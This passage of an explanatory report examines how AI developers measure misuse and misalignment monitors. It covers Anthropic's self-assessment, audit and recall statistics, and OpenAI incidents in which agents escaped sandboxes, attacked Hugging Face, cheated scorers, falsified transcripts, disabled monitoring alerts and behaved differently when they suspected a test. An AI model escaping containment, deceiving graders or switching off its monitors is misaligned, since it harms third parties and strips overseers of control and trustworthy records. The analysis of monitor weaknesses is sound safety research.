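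One proposal would require companies to draw up "search plans" before scanning private messages. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a company would apparently have to describe its technology and its safeguards against errors. In September, even Germany's negotiators were unsure what "search plan" meant.

Wilde proposes separate rules for known and new images. Companies that match known images would regularly publish results measured on unfiltered traffic. No one could order a search for new images without a registered plan for establishing ground truth, including who would do it and when. If all companies had to follow the same plan, they could no longer each choose their own definition of an error after seeing the results, though rare misses would still be just as hard to find.

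## Anthropic's monitoring of live conversations, and deployments it cannot read

The error rates that messaging companies publish in Europe concern material their software flagged, so they show almost nothing about what it missed. To find misses, a company has to recheck conversations its filters let through. Since June 2026, Anthropic has done this partly with self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation for signs of misuse right after replying.

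### How Claude assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each reply, the system briefly instructs Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a compact assessment of whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason.

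The check takes little extra computation because the results of Claude's processing of the conversation are still in memory. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that it adds less than 2% to the computation required. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The lower overhead lets Anthropic check far more than a small sample. Business Today reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and works with every Claude model released since Fable 5.

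Users never see the assessments, and a flag does not stop the conversation. Anthropic reviews flagged conversations later and uses its real-time classifiers for blocking. Self-assessment therefore cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can lead to a ban before the user gets many more.

### Agreement with another model

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model instructed to look for misuse. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

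The 78% measures how well self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. It is not necessarily self-assessment's recall, the share of harmful conversations it detects, although Prothom Alo describes it that way. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 70 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 70, it catches about 55. It could also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 30, so its recall could be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

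The two models may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's detection systems run on Claude models with special prompts or extra training, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. If the stronger classifier is one of these, both models may overlook the same disguised request or wrongly flag the same harmless conversation, and the comparison would count either shared mistake as a success.

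Self-assessment's false-positive rate of 1% is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged in shadow deployment. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, self-assessment would raise about 10,000 false flags per million conversations, and under 1% of its flags would be correct. However, self-assessment looks for many kinds of misuse, which together are much more common than attempts to build weapons. If 1% of conversations were potentially harmful, about 44% of its flags would be correct. In either case, reviewers can use the priority score to start with the most serious flags.

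Some of the "false positives" may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed, in which case the actual false-positive rate is below 1%. To find out, people would have to review a random sample of the conversations where the two models disagreed.

### What it found in real traffic

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In August, for example, self-assessment detected more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities, according to Prothom Alo.

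Anthropic also compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known abuse images, but only on its own products. This check cannot detect written material or anything users send through another company's app, and the August case may have involved one of these.

Finding misuse by real users that other methods missed proves that those methods had gaps in deployment, which no laboratory test can prove. It is much weaker evidence about how many gaps remain. The 100,000 incidents all came from one customer, so they count as one discovery, much as 100 wordings of one jailbreak count as one test. Someone who misuses the model through three careful requests a month is much harder to notice.

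Anthropic's researchers also tested whether Claude could recognise kinds of misuse that were missing from its self-assessment training. They left out all examples of fraud and cyberattacks, and Claude still identified 90% of such cases, Prothom Alo reports. This is encouraging, but Claude would have encountered both subjects in its general training. A kind of harm that nobody has described yet would be a harder test, and nobody could write test cases for it in advance.

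Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one reported case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. These newer models' safeguards may have deterred people or blocked them early. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the period ended, and more careful misusers may have escaped notice. The cases also can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel.

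A monitor can miss misuse even if it reads every conversation, as one of the cases shows. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance and flight-control software for missiles. The group divided the work among many conversations so that none revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

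### Can a model that was fooled notice it?

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment relies on the model to report a mistake it has just made. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude that a request is harmless, Claude may still believe that when it assesses its answer. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but the attacker has not spent the whole conversation persuading it.

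This is a serious objection, but the separation is only partial, because an outside classifier also reads the attacker's words. People have found jailbreaks that defeat both a model and its classifiers. With self-assessment, an attacker has to get the model to give a harmful answer and also to judge that answer harmless. Because the verdict is hidden, the attacker cannot easily find out which attempts succeeded at both.

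According to press accounts of Anthropic's attack test, attackers succeeded 79% of the time with no safeguard, 54% with self-assessment alone and 25% with real-time blocking. Since self-assessment doesn't block anything, "success" presumably means getting a harmful answer without being flagged. On that reading, self-assessment caught about 32% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Real-time blocking stopped about 68% of them.

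The 32% is far below the 78% agreement on ordinary traffic, as O'Shei's objection predicts. But disguised requests are harder for any reader to recognise, so a separate model might also have done badly. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic could give the same transcripts to a copy of Claude that had not taken part in the conversations. If that copy caught many more attacks, the original conversation must have influenced the verdict.

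O'Shei expects businesses to combine self-assessment with fixed controls "that the model cannot talk itself out of". Anthropic also keeps its other safeguards and acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harm when users try to evade it.

### Reading a sample of unflagged conversations

Self-assessment adds a second detector, but someone still has to estimate what both miss. The most direct method is an audit in which reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that no safeguard flagged.

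In the earlier example, a filter catches 95 harmful conversations in a million and leaves about 995,000 unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of that size would contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the filter could have missed up to about 1,000 harmful conversations. Its recall could be as low as 95 / (95 + 1,000), or about 9%, although in the example it is 95%.

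The table shows how slowly the result improves as reviewers read more conversations, assuming they find nothing and spend five minutes on each.

| Conversations read | Misses still possible | Lowest possible recall | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 9% | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 24% | 830 hours |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 49% | 2,500 hours |
| 100,000 | about 28 | 77% | 8,300 hours |
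| 237,000 | about 11 | 90% | 20,000 hours |

The review in the last row would take one person about ten years. It would probably not give a clean result anyway, because a sample of 237,000 has about a three in four chance of including at least one of the example's five missed conversations.

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on suspicious cases. Suppose they read the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores and one in 100 of the rest. They would count each miss among the rest 100 times, because it stands for 100 conversations. If most misses fall just below the threshold, about 20,000 readings would give a better estimate this way than with a purely random sample. But a good jailbreak gets a low score, so reviewers would still have only a one in 100 chance of reading it.

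Audits are much better at finding large-scale misuse. Suppose the August case made up 100,000 of a month's 100 million conversations, or one in 1,000. Someone reading 3,000 conversations at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the case.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. If they notice only half of the harmful conversations, 3,000 clean readings are consistent with up to about 2,000 misses instead of 1,000. Reviewers reading one conversation at a time could have approved every part of the Yemeni missile software. To detect that kind of misuse, they would need to sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and read each one's history.

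The sample must also be drawn from all the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns conversations that the company's biological-weapons filters never checked. An audit of only the conversations that a filter had passed would miss these, though any misuse in them would be just as harmful.

### Comparing two detectors

Anthropic can also estimate misses from the overlap between two detectors. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

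Suppose detector A finds 80 harmful conversations, detector B finds 60, and 48 are the same. B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the conversations that A missed, then B's 60 are also 60% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different conversations, so both missed an estimated eight. A's estimated recall is 80% and B's is 60%. Nobody has to read the unflagged conversations, but people do have to confirm that the flagged ones are harmful.

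If both detectors miss the same kind of conversation, the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall is too high. Suppose there are another 100 harmful conversations in a code that neither detector recognizes. A would still find 80 conversations, B would find 60, and 48 would be found by both. The estimated total would therefore still be 100, but the true total would be 200 and A's true recall would be 40%.

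The result is also distorted if the only thing the two filters share is that the same cases are hard for both. In the earlier example, where each filter misses 1% of easy attacks and 91% of hard ones, each catches 900 of 1,000 attacks, and about 883 of these are caught by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 917 attacks, which suggests that hardly any got past both filters, when 83 did. Each filter's estimated recall is 98%, but its true recall is 90%.

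Ryan reports that Anthropic advises developers to publish the statistical uncertainty of their test results. For detectors A and B, the usual 95% interval would be about 92 to 108 harmful conversations. This interval would be misleading on its own, because it covers only chance variation and is calculated as if the detectors' misses were unrelated.

The same criticism applies to the 78% agreement between self-assessment and the stronger classifier. That figure would be a fair estimate of self-assessment's recall if all of the classifier's flags were correct and the two models' misses were unrelated. If the models tend to miss the same conversations, the true recall is lower.

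Very different detectors give better estimates, but the method requires their errors to be completely uncorrelated. Even the errors of Anthropic's activation probe and its separate classifier are only "somewhat uncorrelated", according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). A source that doesn't read the conversations would have errors less correlated with the monitor's. If victims and police independently identified 50 misused accounts, and the monitor had already flagged 30 of them, its estimated recall would be 60%. That estimate could still be wrong, because people the police notice may be less careful than those they don't.

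### Planting known cases

Testers can create harmful conversations themselves and mix them into live traffic. Because they know how many they planted, they can measure recall on those conversations directly, without searching for unknown misses. If the monitor flags 170 of 200 planted conversations, its recall on them is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 90%.

Planted cases also test the people who review the flags, provided they aren't told which cases are planted. If reviewers recognise 136 of the 170 flagged cases as harmful and dismiss the rest, the whole process has caught 68% of the 200 planted cases. The same method can check an audit. Testers could add 50 known harmful conversations to the audit sample, and if reviewers notice only 25, the testers should double the audit's estimate of missed conversations.

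The results depend on how closely the planted cases resemble real misuse. Testers can imitate known operations, for example by splitting a project across separate conversations as the Yemeni group did, but they can't imitate a method that nobody has discovered. A new account that makes one alarming request also doesn't look like a customer whose behaviour changes over several months.

Self-assessment has another problem, because Claude both takes part in the planted conversation and judges it. If Claude recognises a planted case as a test and flags it for that reason, the measured recall will be too high. Testers could reduce this risk by taking the opening messages of real misuse, removing personal details, and replaying them from a test account.

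Developers can plant cases in the work of autonomous AI agents too, if they make sure that an undetected case can do no damage.

### When customers hold the transcripts

All three methods require someone to read conversations or confirm flags, and some businesses do not want Anthropic to do either. Before Fable 5, eligible businesses could use Claude under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic did not keep their conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation and deleting it immediately is not enough.

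For example, when a thief uses stolen passwords or access keys, each request can look ordinary, and only a change in behaviour over time reveals the theft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. But many banks, law firms and health companies must follow strict rules about who may see their data. Anthropic therefore announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no stored conversations to search for such patterns.

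The public beta opened on 23 November. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes how it works. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns of misuse across them and creates a file on each suspicious pattern, listing the kind of harm and the transcripts involved. Anthropic calls this incident file a "Safety Case", but it is not a safety argument. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic within seven days. Anthropic sees data about the monitoring, but not the prompts or answers.

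Anthropic can still count the flags and use customers' reports to estimate precision. Suppose it sends out 200 files, and customers confirm 20, dismiss 120 and don't answer about the other 60. Precision is 14% among the answered files, but it could be from 10% to 40% among all 200, depending on the 60 unanswered ones. Customers may also apply different standards, since one bank might call an employee's hacking exercise misuse and another routine security work.

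How far Anthropic can trust a company's report depends on who is responsible for the misuse. If someone has stolen the company's keys, the company is the victim and has good reason to investigate. If an employee has broken the law, the company may want to deal with the matter quietly. If the company itself is misusing Claude, Anthropic is asking it to judge its own conduct.

Anthropic can no longer read a random sample of these customers' unflagged conversations, so it cannot audit for misses. The customers could read the samples themselves and send Anthropic only the totals. If 100 companies each read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and found no harmful ones, the combined result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one unflagged conversation in 100,000 was harmful. The companies would first need to agree on a definition of harm, and some would have to be willing to report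 embarrassing results. Customers could also plant test cases in their own traffic, much as many security teams already send colleagues fake phishing emails.

Some evidence would remain hard to assemble. Abdullahi describes an operation against about 50 organisations, whose attackers divided tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If attackers split such an operation across ten companies' accounts, each company's reviewers would see only part of it. Anthropic might notice that ten companies had received similar flags in the same week, but it could not read the transcripts to see whether the flags were connected. It also cannot train its models on the transcripts, so a miss that one customer finds will not improve the safeguards for others unless that customer shares the details.

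The system also excludes some uses of Claude, including files that customers upload through one of its APIs, the results of batch requests, and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. If a customer has no flags, there may have been no misuse, or the misuse may have occurred in a use that the system does not monitor.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model receives no flags and no reports from customers, and it cannot count misuse or ban anyone. Users run the model on their own computers, where they can switch off a separate filter or train the model to stop refusing.

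Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests of the model itself. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results of 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. Every closed model from a leading developer did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

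These figures probably understate the difference in practice. A closed model's developer can add monitoring and bans to the refusals that the test measured. The open-weight model's 44% applies to the version its developer released, and someone who removed its refusals would get answers to far more of the prompts. Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way. They recommend having experts judge whether the resulting program is dangerous.

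Testers can measure how much time, money and skill it takes to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This measure is similar to the hours of attack that developers report for closed models, but it stops being useful sooner, because once one person publishes a copy without safeguards, everyone else can download it.

A more useful test measures what the model can do after testers remove its safeguards. If the model gives attackers no significant help without them, the developer doesn't need to show that the safeguards work. This argument weakens as people find ways to improve the model with further training or better tools, so someone has to repeat the test after release.

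Other companies hold some information about real use of open-weight models. A company that offers such a model through its own website can monitor its users, read a sample of their conversations and plant test cases, much as Anthropic does. The results apply only to people who use that website, and anyone planning serious misuse has good reason to run the model privately instead.

Evidence of private use mostly appears when police seize a computer, a victim reports an attack or researchers find traces of AI in malicious software. In one case Anthropic found, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks, unwire.hk reports. Anthropic could detect the programming work and close the account. But the finished system used models that ran locally, so the ban did not affect it, and the system's later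 use would not appear in Anthropic's records.

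## Monitors that watch AI agents at OpenAI

Anthropic uses its self-assessment to find people who misuse a model. Developers also have to watch their own AI agents, which can do harmful things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents did this several times in 2026, and the company published accounts of what its monitors caught and missed. The table compares three of the incidents.

| | Long-running model | Attack on Hugging Face | Escape during training |
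|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Reported in July | July | September |
| Monitoring in place | Limited access, with controls mainly on single actions | Network security tools, with reasoning monitors focused on coding work | Reasoning monitors extended to training runs |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring system |
| Delay | Short, but outsiders had already used a result the model posted | About eight days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's alert | Up to 15 minutes |

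### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own entries.

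In another case, the model got around a security check by taking steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. This monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.

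To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of cases, the recall or the false alarm rate. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, if the command had not timed out. That miss might not count as low severity if it were judged by what the model attempted rather than by the outcome.

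OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over several weeks. This is mild evidence that the changes helped, though not that the monitor was responsible, since OpenAI had also retrained the model. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions, so the results cover more than one version of them.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the pause but objects to the attitude behind such repairs. He thinks people have come to expect misaligned models (models that don't behave as their developers want) and respond only when the misalignment causes a practical problem for a planned deployment. A monitor can make such a model safer to use without correcting the cause of its misbehaviour.

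### Four warnings before OpenAI understood the attack

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment and switched off its usual cyber filters so that they would not hide the models' abilities. Agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes four occasions on which people or tools noticed something wrong:

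- On or around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after a shared service had crashed, an alert led responders to discover that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
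- On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The 19 July alert concerned agents' actions against OpenAI's infrastructure, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered its role in that attack partly because the agents had also acted against OpenAI's own systems.

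Two of OpenAI's tools raised alerts before the attack but did not prevent it, so whether the tools succeeded depends on whether we count alerts or attacks prevented. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A laboratory evaluation of the security tool would have counted its result on 27 June as a success, although the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came 22 days later.

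OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding work, not research tests. The attack therefore provides little evidence of how well those monitors recognise misbehaviour, but it shows that a company can have a good monitor and not run it where the worst failure occurs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. Sizewell B's hard-wired backup was valuable because a software fault could not disable it. A monitor has less of this independence if an agent can read its credentials, even if the agent never uses them.

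### What outside investigators could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the attack. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to solve properly.

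These 700 agents shared information and methods, so they should count as roughly one incident in an estimate of a monitor's recall, as should the 100,000 incidents linked to one of Anthropic's customers.

Even afterwards, the investigators had difficulty establishing what had happened. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators initially mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project and realized the mistake only on their third visit. Their data also left out a small fraction of the relevant activity.

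About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created, though METR considers all of them small in scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different copies of the record. The difference matters because anyone who replays an incident to test a monitor needs an accurate recording.

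METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that the report notes every important removal. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope, so METR did not check whether the company's new monitors would have caught the attack.

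### Replaying the attack

OpenAI claimed in August that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later said that it had replayed the recorded activity and that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach.

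The 30-minute figure depends on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI records an agent reaching the public internet early on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data. If the alert came a little over 30 hours before the breach, "escaped" probably refers to a later event, on the night of 9 July, when an agent took over the machine hosting its sandbox and then reached the internet.

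Even an alert 30 hours ahead would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If both steps go as planned, an agent could keep running for roughly an hour after detection. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several, so a pause within an hour might have been soon enough. A replay cannot test whether tired staff will interrupt an expensive experiment at night, but unannounced drills could.

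OpenAI makes two other claims about safeguards it already used in its products. The first is that its cyber filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is not very informative, because every ExploitGym task asks for an attack, and a filter that flags every answer cannot distinguish an agent doing its assigned task from one attacking another company.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because the review comes before the action, a correct flag could prevent harm. But the reviewer's value also depends on how often it would interrupt agents that were doing nothing wrong.

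### The September escape and the disabled alerts

In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused further work with its most capable models.

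This case is better evidence than the replay, because the monitor was working live and nobody had chosen the case in advance. It is also the clearest sign that OpenAI's response had improved since June. But even if it were a random sample of serious escapes, one detection out of one would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least 5% of them. The sample is not random, because OpenAI might never have learned of an escape that its monitors missed. The model also reached the internet, so the monitor limited the failure but did not prevent it.

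In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts during two internal coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A record with few alerts may therefore not mean that agents behaved well. OpenAI was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring and did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

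A week without alerts is usually weak evidence that agents behaved well, and it may be no evidence at all if the agents can change the alerts. Before counting such a week as evidence, OpenAI would need separate evidence that the monitor was working all week, such as harmless test signals that should trigger it every hour. Those signals would have to pass through the same parts of the system as a real alert. Otherwise, they could keep arriving after an agent had disabled the parts that only real alerts use.

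### Recorded and simulated incidents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a monitoring system with several layers. The first layer is a set of activation probes. A second model then reviews the monitored agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigative agent can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. Kumari reports that the simulations include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

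Layers can reduce cost without improving recall. If each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, three layers that each catch 90% of the incidents they receive will together catch about 73%. The later layers mostly remove false alarms. To raise recall, some of them must also examine activity that the first layer marked as harmless.

False alarms matter more when staff have to pause any flagged work they cannot clear in time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym runs in July. If a monitor falsely flagged one in 1,000 of 30,000 agents, responders would receive 30 false alerts and have half an hour to dismiss each. Researchers whose experiments kept stopping would press for a higher alert threshold, and recall measured at the old threshold would no longer apply.

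The two replays that OpenAI has described test slightly different things. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fed recorded activity to the new monitors. This shows whether the monitors recognise the agents' exact actions, but not how the agents would react to being stopped. For the long-running model, OpenAI recreated the situations and let the model act again. The model could respond to the safeguards, but it did not always attempt the same thing, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct each environment perfectly. If the rerun contains fewer bad actions, it takes some work to tell whether the monitor prevented them or the model never attempted them.

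In both kinds of replay, the developers knew about the failure before they built or adjusted the monitor. Success in these tests shows that they have probably fixed a known weakness, which is worth confirming because repairs sometimes fail. It is poor evidence that the monitor would catch new kinds of failure. Nobody at OpenAI had anticipated that agents would use a software service as a message board, so a replay set assembled in April would not have included an example of this behavior.

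The number of real incidents is also small. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. If a monitor caught all 44 in a replay, that would show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 93%, provided the 44 were a random sample of all such failures. But somebody had to notice each of them, so the failures hardest for monitors to detect are probably missing.

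Developers could learn more from the same incidents by withholding some of them from the people who build the monitors. They could also freeze a version of the monitor, wait six months and test it on the incidents that occurred in the meantime. The September escape comes close to such a test, although it resembled July's failure, in which a model also reached the internet from a closed environment.

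More cases would also help. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. With that access, they could vary an incident to see how much it had to change before the monitor missed it.

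Simulations can include failures that have not happened yet, but only those somebody has imagined. A live agent may also notice that a simulation is artificial, a problem that recordings do not have.

### Agents that recognise a test

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that a training method greatly reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. However, the models were increasingly able to recognise when their alignment was being tested, so some of the improvement could have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test.

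Suppose, for example, that an agent misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of them. If it suspects a test in 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in 4.5% of that work, more than four times the measured rate.

Measurements of a monitor are less reliable for two reasons. In 1,000 of these tests, the agent would misbehave about 10 times instead of 50, which leaves fewer cases for estimating recall. The agent might also misbehave more or less openly in a test than in real work, so the monitor's recall in tests could be higher or lower than its recall in real work. Testers can get more cases by instructing an agent to misbehave, but they then measure how well the monitor detects instructed attacks, which may differ from those an agent would choose for itself.

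Recognising a test does not always make agents behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were in an evaluation, and many cheated to pass it. They also tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. METR's figure of about 7% therefore measures how often agents successfully altered the transcripts, not how often they recognised a test. But it does show that agents' behaviour can depend on what they think an examiner will look at.

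An agent can also behave differently in a test and in real use because its instructions and software differ. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. This is encouraging for customers, but it also means that a test with one set of instructions and software is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with another, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

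Developers can look in an agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour when those signs are present and absent. This comparison is useful but incomplete, because an agent may suspect a test without writing that down. Replaying the opening of a real task can make suspicion less likely, as it can with planted cases of misuse. Auditing real traffic avoids the problem, but auditors then face the same shortage of confirmed cases as Anthropic does when it looks for misuse.

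### When written reasoning reveals less

Much of the evidence from 2026 depends on agents writing down what they intend to do. OpenAI reports that the models in the Hugging Face incident were "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scorer. A monitor that reads such reasoning has a much easier task than one that has to infer intentions from actions.

OpenAI has said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, is harder to monitor. Results from earlier models may therefore overstate how well the same monitors work on Astra. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 incidents, 30 of them from the agent's actions alone and 60 only because of its reasoning. If a new model's reasoning reveals its intentions half as often, the same monitor will catch about 60, and its recall will fall by a third.

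The developer can estimate this risk before switching models by hiding the reasoning in old transcripts and running the monitor again. In the example, recall would fall to 30%, the level the company could still count on if the reasoning became useless. To measure the monitor's actual recall on Astra, OpenAI would need incidents or simulations involving Astra. Activation probes do not need readable reasoning, but Astra would need its own probes.

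Training can also make the problem worse, because an agent that is penalised whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may learn to stop writing down its bad behaviour while continuing it. The monitor would then raise fewer alerts, just as it would if the agent had improved. To tell whether the agent has improved or is hiding its behaviour, developers need a measure of bad behaviour that was not used in training, such as an audit of the agent's effects on files and networks. Part of OpenAI's October publication covers monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide or evade.

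### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce safety cases before major training runs. The usual time for a safety case is before release, but the year's incidents suggest that this can be too late. The message board first appeared during training in May, and September's escape also happened during training. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

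*Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that a safety case concerns a particular system in a given context. Before training, the model does not exist yet, so a developer can describe only the context and has to predict the system. In July, OpenAI's reviews of its training records showed that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one run. An argument based on the model's behaviour at the start of that run would have been wrong by the end.

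A developer could answer this by relying less on predictions about the model and arguing instead that the training environment would contain even a badly behaved agent, that monitors cover every run with access to tools, and that staff will stop the run if specified signs appear. These safeguards exist before training begins, so outsiders could test them, for example by attacking the sandbox or simulating an alert at three in the morning. OpenAI's plan after the July attack already includes thresholds for intervening during training.

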